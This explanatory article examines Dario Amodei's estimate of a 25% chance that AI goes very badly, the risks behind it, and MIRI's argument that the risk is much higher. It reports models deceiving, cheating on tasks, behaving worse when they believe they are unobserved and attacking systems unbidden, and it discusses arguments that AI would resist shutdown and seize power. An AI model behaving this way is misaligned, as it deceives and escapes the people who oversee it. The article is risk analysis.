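# Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly

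## What Amodei said, and what he was asked

The journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)" at a summit in Washington, D.C., on 17 September 2025. The term is shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale disaster. Amodei answered, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He had given similar estimates since 2023 and gave another in June 2026.

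Amodei studied neuroscience before he turned to AI, first at the Chinese internet company Baidu and then at Google. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. There he developed the idea of scaling laws, which predict that language models improve when developers simply add data and computing power. He left in 2020, and the next year he and six others, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. Bloomberg's film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) recounts this history.

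He has given two explanations for leaving OpenAI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, he said it was necessary to get such an important technology right, because the models are unpredictable and hard to control: "we grow them more than we build them." In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the long version of his interview with Bloomberg, he emphasized trust and said that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave. He now runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology he warns about. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a coming stock-market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

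### The exchange in Washington

Axios, a US news site, ran the summit. VandeHei, its co-founder and chief executive, interviewed Amodei on stage with Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder and then its head of policy. Much of the conversation was about other things. Amodei said that chips might be the only advantage the United States has over China in AI. He also talked at length about work. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that he warned that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, with unemployment perhaps reaching double digits, and suggested a tax on AI companies to help people through the change. When VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared that it was creating a monster, Clark answered that they worried about it a lot. Axios (2025) published a list of takeaways from the summit the next day, which includes Amodei's comments on chips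 and jobs but doesn't mention the 25%.

Asked about p(doom), Amodei told VandeHei, "I really hate that term," according to Axios' report *Amodei on AI*. He still gave a 25% chance that AI goes very badly and a 75% chance that things go "really, really well".

Axios described VandeHei's question to Amodei in two ways. According to its post on the day, VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Its article explained p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, and "specifically that it destroys humanity". These are different questions, because an engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a disaster but would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could answer either one.

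Other outlets supplied their own interpretations. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's headline tied the 25% to job losses and security risks, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. Amodei said on the same stage that he suspected the government would have to step in and provide for people during the transition, which suggests he put the chance of job losses above 25%.

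The 25% and the 75% add up to 100%, so taken literally, they leave no room for a mixed future, such as one with new cures and a decade of mass unemployment. Yet that is roughly the future Amodei had been describing. On a literal reading, double-digit unemployment would have to count either as part of things going really, really well or as part of the disaster. More likely, he was speaking loosely and dividing the future by whether humanity gets through the arrival of very capable AI. The 75% would then cover everything short of disaster, including many outcomes that few people would say had gone well.

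### What p(doom) means

The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community. Rationalists are a loose movement of people who try to reason more accurately, and they took an early interest in the dangers of AI. For years the term was used only by rationalists and AI researchers, as shorthand and partly as a dark joke.

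The term reached the general public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and well-known scientists began to warn about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems. In July, the magazine Fast Company and the Australian broadcaster ABC explained the term to their readers, and in December Kevin Roose of The New York Times described it as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. By then interviewers were asking AI executives for their estimates, which is how Amodei came to give one even though he hates the term.

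Any p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something, rather than a frequency counted from past cases. An insurer can estimate a 60-year-old driver's chance of an accident this year from records of many other 60-year-old drivers, but nobody has records of other civilizations that built machines more capable than themselves. Amodei's 25% therefore describes how strongly he believes that AI will go very badly, and to learn anything about AI from it, one has to ask what that belief is based on.

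One traditional way to give a subjective probability a definite meaning is through bets. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance should think it fair to risk one dollar to win three if it happens. For doom, this bet is only a thought experiment, because the winner might not survive to collect. Another way is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About a quarter of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 25% should happen. Testing this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A single forecast of 25% is consistent with either outcome, so what happens with AI will not on its own show whether Amodei's estimate was a good one.

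An estimate can also be conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of one thing assuming that another happens. Here the usual condition is that someone builds "powerful AI", Amodei's term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei's answer, as Axios reported it, includes no such condition or date.

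Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI ever arrives, and that an AI disaster is impossible without it. If 25% is that person's overall risk, then the risk once powerful AI arrives is 0.25 divided by 0.80, or about 31%. If the 25% already assumes its arrival, the overall risk is 0.25 times 0.80, or 20%. The difference between the two readings shrinks as the person becomes more confident that powerful AI is coming. Amodei, who likes to describe progress in AI as a smooth exponential, sounds fairly confident, so the two readings are probably close for him.

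"Doom" is the vaguest part. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) the word covers literal human extinction for some people, and for others the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Researchers who study such risks draw a line between two kinds of disaster:

- A **catastrophe** is a very large harm from which humanity could recover. Studies set their own thresholds, such as one million deaths.
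- An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

A catastrophe is existential if humanity can never recover from it, regardless of the number of deaths. A collapse of civilization would therefore not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, even if that took three centuries. An existential catastrophe can also leave people alive, for instance under AI systems that they can no longer correct or stop.

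One person's estimate can more than double depending on how a bad outcome is defined. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at only about 20%.

### The figure from 2023 to 2026

Amodei was giving numbers of this kind at least two years before the summit. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports on a Fortune magazine conference in Utah in July 2023, where Fortune's Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about the existential risks of AI. Amodei listed short-, medium- and long-term dangers and put existential risk at the extreme end of the long-term ones. He told the audience not to "freak out about" it, because it was not going to happen tomorrow.

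Amodei gave the number only afterwards, when Kahn asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He said his guess was that things would go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". The 2023 figure therefore answered a question about his general outlook, and "go wrong" is milder than anything he has said since. As he later did in Washington, he contrasted a likely very good future with a bad one.

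In June 2025, three months before the summit, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) listed 10% to 25% as Amodei's figure on record. Cryptorank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, an undated report of an interview, gives the same range as his probability of a catastrophic event with far-reaching consequences for human civilization, though its headline includes only the upper end. The 25% he gave at the summit was therefore the top of a range already attributed to him.

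Someone who finds every value between 10% and 25% equally plausible should act as though the probability were the average, 17.5%. A flat 25% is a noticeably more pessimistic estimate. Amodei may have become more pessimistic in the summer of 2025, or he may just have rounded up on stage.

The next statement suggests that the 25% figure was rounded. In June 2026 Bloomberg published two versions of journalist Emily Chang's interview with Amodei. In the longer one, Chang asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. Video Highlight's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* lists a chapter called "Civilization collapse" that begins less than a minute after that question. According to the summary that accompanies the interview's transcript, Amodei reaffirmed in that chapter a 10% to 25%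 chance of civilizational collapse and argued that Anthropic's actions lower that chance more than they raise it.

*Dario Amodei's full picture*, the AI Corner newsletter's account of the film, quotes part of an exchange about the number. The passage begins by saying that nobody would board an airplane that had a 25% chance of crashing. It continues, "That's right. 25% is too high," and says the goal is to make the probability "much, much lower". The newsletter attributes all of this to Amodei, but "That's right" reads like a reply, so Chang probably made the airplane comparison and Amodei agreed.

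In order, the figures are 10% or 20%, then 10% to 25%, then 25%, then 10% to 25% again. They show no clear trend. The upper end rose by five points at some time after July 2023, a small change for such round numbers, and the single figure from September 2025 lies within the range he gave both before and after it. Axios reported both versions on 9 September 2026, giving his estimate as 25% in one article and 10% to 25% in another.

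The estimate's steadiness is a little surprising, given how much changed in between. In the summer of 2023 Anthropic was a young company that had just raised $450 million. By June 2026 it was withholding a model, Mythos, from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Perhaps the dangers and the defenses grew together and cancelled out. There are hints of this in the Bloomberg interview, where Amodei called AI "a bigger and bigger risk" and a while later described himself as "increasingly optimistic" that humanity would get through.

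The number may also have been too imprecise to reflect the change. Amodei has said something similar about his forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When Chang asked whether he still stood by the 50%, he said that he did not know what would happen and had only meant to give "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". He also complained that people cut his remarks down to three seconds. He may take more care over the probability of collapse. But if he chooses both numbers equally loosely, then he means much the same thing by 10% and 25%, that collapse is too likely to ignore but less likely than not.

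Amodei's description of the bad outcome has changed more than his estimate has. In 2023 he said AI might "go wrong". In Washington he said things might go "really, really badly", and by 2026 he was discussing the collapse of civilization, which is the most definite and most severe of the three. Even a collapse need not be permanent, and none of these phrases means that everyone dies. Axios's paraphrase of the question, that AI "destroys humanity", is stronger than any of them.

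## Amodei's reasons, and why he says the risk can be changed

In Washington, Amodei raised the dangers of AI models acting on their own, national security going wrong, and severe job loss. Four months later, in January 2026, he published a much fuller list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which sorts the risks of AI into five classes, explains how each could lead to disaster, and proposes defenses. The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's belief that people can reduce the risk depends on those remedies.

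### What he means by powerful AI

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than Nobel Prize winners and able to work alone for days or weeks. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the open internet. It can order materials or give people instructions, and it asks questions when necessary, as a capable employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies can run on the computers that trained it, alone or in teams, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

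In January he saw a "decent chance" that such AI would arrive within one or two years, and a very strong chance that it would within the next few. He based this partly on the decade-long record of the scaling laws and partly on a feedback loop. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next AI, and he thought the loop might be only a year or two from running without people. He concedes that progress could slow and make his concerns moot.

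To find the risks, he imagines that 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The adviser would want to know what the geniuses intend, whether terrorists could hire them, and whether a government or company could use them to seize power. Even if none of these dangers arose, the geniuses might wreck the economy by being so productive, or change the world too fast for anyone to cope.

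### AI that acts on its own

A country of geniuses could probably take over the world if it chose to, so for Amodei the question is whether AI would ever choose to. He rejects two confident answers. The first is that it could never happen, because developers train models to do what people ask, and nobody worries that a robot vacuum cleaner will murder someone. He responds by citing several years of evidence that models have deceived people, flattered them, schemed and cheated on tasks.

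Amodei also rejects the opposite view, that AI is bound to seek power at humanity's expense. Its proponents argue that developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, and does so in the real world once it is capable enough. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model pursues one narrow goal with relentless logic, but Anthropic's researchers find that models are messier than that. Models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from it. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal.

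His own argument needs fewer assumptions. He argues that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these behaviors will be destructive, and some will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to do longer tasks. A very capable model with a behavior that is coherent, persistent and destructive could threaten everyone, and the argument doesn't depend on predicting which behavior that will be. In his deliberately odd examples, a model that has read a lot of science fiction about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. Another might conclude that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

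Amodei's most telling evidence comes from an experiment on cheating. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without taking on the bad character. Critics object that experiments like this entrap the model. Amodei replies that Anthropic used these same environments in real training, so real training can contain traps that nobody set on purpose.

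Amodei doesn't expect rival AIs to keep each other in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models could all fail together. He doesn't much trust testing before release either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and when researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it believe it was unobserved, it behaved worse.

Anthropic's main defense is to train Claude to have good character. It has written a "constitution" that sets out values and principles for Claude and explains the reasons for them, and it trains Claude to live up to that document. Amodei expects explained principles to hold up better in unfamiliar situations than a list of rules would. In January he considered it realistic that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the constitution's spirit. To check the training, Anthropic uses interpretability,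 the science of looking inside a model to see what it is computing. Researchers can already identify tens of millions of "features" in Claude that match human concepts, and in principle they could find a problem that no test would reveal. Amodei also wants companies to monitor their models in use and publish what goes wrong. He wants laws as well, starting with a requirement that companies disclose their safety practices, because one careless company can endanger everyone even if the others are careful.

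Interpretability is a long way from ruling out hidden dangers in AI models, because nobody can do that while understanding only a tiny part of a model. Olson (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. This can be true even if they have identified tens of millions of features.

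### People who misuse AI

Even if models do exactly what people tell them, Amodei worries that people could misuse them, and the first misuse he discusses is mass murder. Few people now have both the desire and the ability to kill on a huge scale. A person who could make a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose, while an angry loner usually lacks the skill and discipline. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola had failed. Powerful AI could give the loner the missing expertise. Amodei imagines a model guiding an average person through a long process and fixing each mistake along the way, much as technical support would. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

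The danger comes from many small chances adding up. To take invented numbers, suppose that 100 people want to start a plague and AI gives each a 0.1% chance of succeeding in any year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people may try to start a plague. It could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at a particular enemy, and the months of patient work may not suit someone disturbed enough to want to cause one. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since terrorists have shown patience before and one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

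Most of the attacks he describes could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival. His exception is "mirror life", bacteria built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known organisms. Existing organisms might be unable to digest these bacteria, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

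He wants AI companies to block this kind of help. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse and also runs classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and stop dangerous answers. For some models, the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the running cost. A competitor could save that money by not using them, so he expects governments will eventually have to require such protections. He also supports compulsory screening by firms that make DNA to order. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 such firms filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He expects vaccines, protective equipment and air disinfection to help too, but less, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organize the response.

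AI in the hands of a state probably worries him much more. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI wouldn't. Armed drones could follow every citizen, software could read all communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and an AI companion could spend years winning a person over to the ruler's ideas. A country with the best AI could also use it to build still better AI, and might pull so far ahead that no rival could defend itself. Nuclear weapons might not deter that country, because its AI could find enemy submarines, or take control of other countries through surveillance and propaganda without any obvious moment at which to retaliate. He fears this could end in a global totalitarian dictatorship, which could be an existential catastrophe because people might never be able to overthrow it.

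He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat here, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to include. His first defense is to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He would also arm democracies with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He asks only for great caution with fully autonomous weapons, because they have legitimate uses in defense, and he wants enough people involved that a handful could never command a drone army alone. He hopes for an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism and close public scrutiny of companies such as his own.

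### Jobs, wealth and side effects

Axios's report on the essay listed massive job loss first among Amodei's warnings, though the essay discusses it after the threats to security. Amodei says that machines such as the plow and the thresher at first took over part of a farmer's work, which made the rest more valuable. When machines eventually did nearly everything, farmers moved to factories. He doubts that workers will adapt this way again, because AI is improving faster than people can retrain and is learning law, finance and consulting at the same time. It would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. In the past, people could do the work that machines couldn't, but AI companies look for such gaps and train the next model to fill them.

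Great wealth in few hands is a related danger. Ordinary people have political power partly because the economy depends on their work, and if that changes, democracy may weaken. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of US economic output in his day, and Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, had already exceeded that share. Amodei proposes better data on job losses, encouraging companies to use AI to do more rather than to employ fewer people, large-scale philanthropy and, above all, progressive taxation. He regards all of these as ways to gain time.

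None of this amounts to a collapse of civilization on its own, but it could add to the other dangers. Amodei fears that governments will have to deal with rogue models and bioterrorism amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest.

His last class of risk is a catchall for the side effects of very rapid progress. People might alter their own biology and become smarter but less stable. AI could found a religion with millions of followers, or run people's lives so thoroughly that they lose their freedom while feeling content. He offers few specific defenses and mostly hopes that trustworthy AI would help people see such problems coming.

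### No probability, and no "doomerism"

Amodei does not give a probability of disaster in the 20,000-word essay, and he warns that nothing in it is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He says misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has "a measurable probability", but he gives no figure. He also sees a "serious risk" of a major biological attack. If people act decisively and carefully, he writes, "our odds are good". That could mean a 75% chance of success or a 95% chance, and someone who had read only the essay could not tell which he meant.

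Amodei probably still held his 25% estimate when he left it out of the essay. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and Amodei repeated his 10% to 25% range that June. He may have left the number out because he wanted to persuade policymakers and, in his experience, alarming claims about AI backfire.

Amodei rejects what he calls "doomerism". In the narrow sense, this is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls both false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who are sure of disaster stop trying to prevent it. He also uses the word for any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the loudest. He says they talked like preachers or science-fiction writers and called for extreme measures without enough evidence,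 and that the backlash made AI risk a partisan subject. He has the same complaint about people who promise salvation through AI.

In Amodei's usage, someone who reaches a p(doom) of 60% by careful argument and stays ready to revise it need not be a "doomer", so he can reject doomerism and say 25% without contradicting himself. But he also rejects the claim that something will go wrong "by default", which is harder to reconcile with a one-in-four chance of disaster unless the danger comes mainly from what people do.

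### The dice argument

In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He recalled that when he was deciding whether to work on AI at all, some people imagined that building it was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and he thought they were wrong. In his view, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether anyone will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-made AI can also help defend against AI made carelessly or maliciously. The risks will never reach zero, he wrote, but "with the right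 choices, we can make them very small".

Amodei can consistently speak of very small risks and a 25% chance of catastrophe, because a probability need not describe something fixed. A doctor can tell a smoker that he has a 25% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and that he could cut it sharply by quitting. The doctor's 25% already allows for the possibility that he won't quit.

The same reasoning works for AI. Let *G* be the risk of disaster if people make good choices, *B* the risk if they make bad ones, and *q* the chance that they make bad ones. The overall risk is then

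*q* × *B* + (1 − *q*) × *G*.

Amodei has not published values for any of these probabilities, so the ones here are invented. If the risk is 2% with good choices and 50% with bad ones, and *q* is the probability of bad choices, a total risk of 25% requires 0.50*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.25. This gives *q* = 0.23/0.48, or about 48%, so someone with these views would think humanity almost as likely to choose badly as to choose well. About 24 of the 25 percentage points would come from futures with bad choices, and only one from futures in which people chose well but AI still went very badly, so the 25% would largely be a forecast of how people will act.

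Other invented values for *B* change the result a lot. The table shows the chance of bad choices implied by each end of Amodei's range, with the risk under good choices kept at 2%.

| Risk if people choose badly | Chance of bad choices if overall risk is 10% | Chance of bad choices if overall risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 82% |
| 50% | 17% | 48% |
| 80% | 10% | 29% |
| 100% | 8% | 23% |

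The chance of bad choices could be 48% even if each party involved were likely to choose well, because many parties have to, including rival companies and the US and Chinese governments. If there were six, each with an independent 90% chance of choosing well, the chance that all six would do so is only 53%. One bad choice might not be enough for disaster. But in January Amodei was already most worried about the least responsible companies and about whether governments would pass adequate rules. He wrote that even the simplest measures were hard to get adopted with trillions of dollars a year at stake.

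The right choice is also not always clear. Taking more time over safety makes it less likely that people lose control of AI, but it may let a dictatorship catch up. A government that watches everyone can catch bioterrorists, but it will also have built the tools of tyranny. Amodei acknowledges these conflicts, and because of them even well-intentioned people could choose badly.

The calculation also relies on his claim that good choices would make the risk very small. Suppose instead that powerful AI is so hard to control that the risk is 20% with good choices and still 50% with bad ones. An overall risk of 25% then implies only a 17% chance of bad choices, and two-thirds of the risk would come from futures in which people chose well. Ensuring good choices would only lower the risk from 25% to 20%. Mowshowitz (2026) describes much the same divide in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes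 that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within the range of what its approaches can solve. If the problems are well beyond that range, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

Both of these give 25%, so the number alone cannot show which is right. Amodei's experiments partly support him, because in the cheating case a change of wording fixed an alarming problem. But researchers found that problem because the model displayed it. Amodei worries about problems that appear only when it is too late, and fixing visible problems is weak evidence that those can be fixed.

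### Why he grew more worried in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei thought that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June, he believed some of that evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and cited Mythos's ability to find security flaws. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious autonomy risks perhaps soon after. He no longer considered disclosure rules enough and wanted governments to regulate AI models like airplanes, with compulsory technical tests and the power to block any model that failed them.

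Two more developments had alarmed Amodei by September. First, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. He had described this feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in January, and he now feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second development was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

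Both concerns would push up the numbers in the calculation above. Faster progress leaves less time to choose well, and more capable AI makes a bad choice more dangerous. He proposed slowing down, arguing that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers spent it on safety. In January he had called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". In the fall he still opposed a halt, but he had come to see a slower pace as an option. In an interview that month he called the speed of progress a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

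Amodei does not seem to have attached a new number to any of this, but a colleague did offer one. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported that month on a senior researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction, a narrower outcome than things going "really, really badly". When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, he gave no figure. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is the username of Nate Soares, a critic of the company, who quoted those few words to make a case against it.

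Even so, the phrase is hard to reconcile with the June interview, in which Amodei agreed that 25% was too high. Perhaps he had become more hopeful, though nothing else he published that month suggests it. He may also have been trying not to frighten a television audience. The 10% to 25% range he reaffirmed in June appears to be his latest estimate, and it predates both developments that alarmed him in September.

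## The case that the risk is much higher

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI will almost certainly kill everyone if companies keep building it the way they do now. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on this danger for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025, the same week Amodei gave his 25% estimate.

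The book's central claim, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. This is less sweeping than the book's title. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. The argument has four steps.

1. Developers grow AI and do not design it. A model starts as billions of random numbers, which engineers call weights. Training adjusts each weight slightly, over and over, in whatever direction makes good answers more likely. This produces a capable model, but nobody can look at the weights and predict how it will behave. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to reading a person's DNA and trying to work out how they will act.

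2. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, so evolution favored people who enjoyed sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy at all. Developers likewise reward a model for what it does, and can only hope that it wants what they want. A model trained to win people's approval might, once it had enough power, drug them so that they always looked happy. It might also want something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from food.

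3. A system far more capable than people would win a conflict with them. It need not hate anyone. People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and most of them wish orangutans well. An AI could start by paying, persuading or blackmailing people over the internet, then take over infrastructure and robots. It could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes 20 years to grow up. Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make, but anyone can predict that it will beat them.

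4. There may be no second attempt. Engineers usually make new machines safe by watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute wrote separately from the book, argues that this will not work for superintelligence, because safety methods must succeed on the "first critical try". That is the first time an AI really could take over, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them. Earlier tests are a poor guide, since an AI too weak to win has good reason to behave. You would not learn whether a politician abuses power by watching them play a board game.

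Amodei accepts much of this argument. He says Anthropic grows its models more than it builds them, and he thinks a country of AI geniuses would have a good chance of taking over the world if it tried. He also worries about faults that appear only when it is too late. The case for a much higher risk therefore depends mostly on the claim that training does not determine a system's aims. If training reliably gave AI the aims its developers intended, its ability to defeat humanity would matter much less, and nobody would need a second attempt at getting those aims right.

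The main support for that claim is the comparison with evolution. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose estimates appeared earlier, thinks selective breeding is a better comparison because breeders, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, see what they are getting and adjust. He finds it plausible that if careful people kept breeding intelligent creatures for friendliness, the creatures would stay friendly until they were far more capable than any human. MIRI concedes that training is much less random than natural selection, but replies that both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them. Breeders can also recover from failures that AI developers may not survive. Christiano's objection does not show that training will succeed, but it makes it hard to be nearly certain that training will fail.

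The book's argument needs each step to be nearly certain. Suppose the first step is settled, and someone gives each of the other three an 80% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8³, or about 51%. To get above 90%, each needs to be about 97% likely, while 63% for each gives Amodei's 25%. People can therefore find the same argument fairly convincing and still reach very different estimates of the risk. MIRI would probably object to this calculation, because it thinks many different paths lead to disaster and most of the aims an AI might have are incompatible with human life. It compares those aims to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose.

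MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, showed how much that condition matters when he gave his own estimates on Liron Shapira's podcast, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if superintelligence is built with today's methods, but the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at only 60% to 90%. He said "most of my optimism" comes from the possibility that people won't build it that way.

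For illustration, suppose the first probability is 95% and the second is 75%, and that there is no risk unless someone builds superintelligence this way. The chance that someone does is then 0.75 divided by 0.95, or about 79%. Stewart and Amodei both think the outcome depends on what people choose. But Amodei thinks that building AI carefully could make the risk very small, while Stewart thinks that the only way to do that for now is not to build it.

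### Whether AI must seek power

In his January essay, Amodei rejects the argument that AI is bound to seek power because power helps with almost any task. In MIRI's version of the argument, an AI must keep finding ways around obstacles to be useful on a project that takes months. Being switched off or having its goal replaced would be an obstacle to nearly any goal, so the AI would resist both even without a survival instinct. It would also gather resources because they help with almost everything.

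Amodei denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He thinks people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be false. He argues that real models have many humanlike motives rather than a single narrow goal. He also argues that training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve, so the model need not work out the means for itself and discover that power would help.

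MIRI answered the first part by quoting Yudkowsky, whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces in his review of the essay. Yudkowsky says the number of goals makes no difference. People in the field often imagine an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow. An AI that also wanted staples and giant mechanical clocks would give each a value and add them up. More resources would still raise the total, so the AI would still want more resources.

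This answers the point about a single goal well, but it doesn't answer the second part of the objection. An accountant has many aims and could achieve most of them more easily by controlling the company, yet hardly any accountants try to take over. They have learned how people do the job, and working that way rules out most means of gaining power. Amodei is betting that training can give AI similar habits.

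Mowshowitz replies that the habits would not last. He argues that even an AI guided by virtues or rules rather than consequences could conclude that it ought to become more powerful. He accepts that current models are psychologically complex, but sees the complexity as a way of coping with their limitations. As those limitations disappear, he expects AI to "get over it" and act optimally, as he says people do when they become very good at something. His prediction concerns systems far more capable than any that Amodei's researchers have studied, so the behavior of today's models cannot confirm it or rule it out.

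Mowshowitz also agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Amodei looks only a short way ahead in the January essay. Amodei considers a country of geniuses but says little about what they would build. Mowshowitz thinks they would improve AI so quickly that humanity would pass the point of no return before most of the essay's other questions came up. This criticism is fair for the January essay but less so for Amodei's later writing, because by the fall he was worried that AI-driven progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

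Stewart's main complaint is about the word "inevitable". "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he told Shapira. He thinks the question is whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course, and that arguing against certainty doesn't settle it. He also thinks Amodei has the burden of proof backward. He argues that a company building something that might kill everyone should have to show that it won't, rather than critics having to prove that it will.

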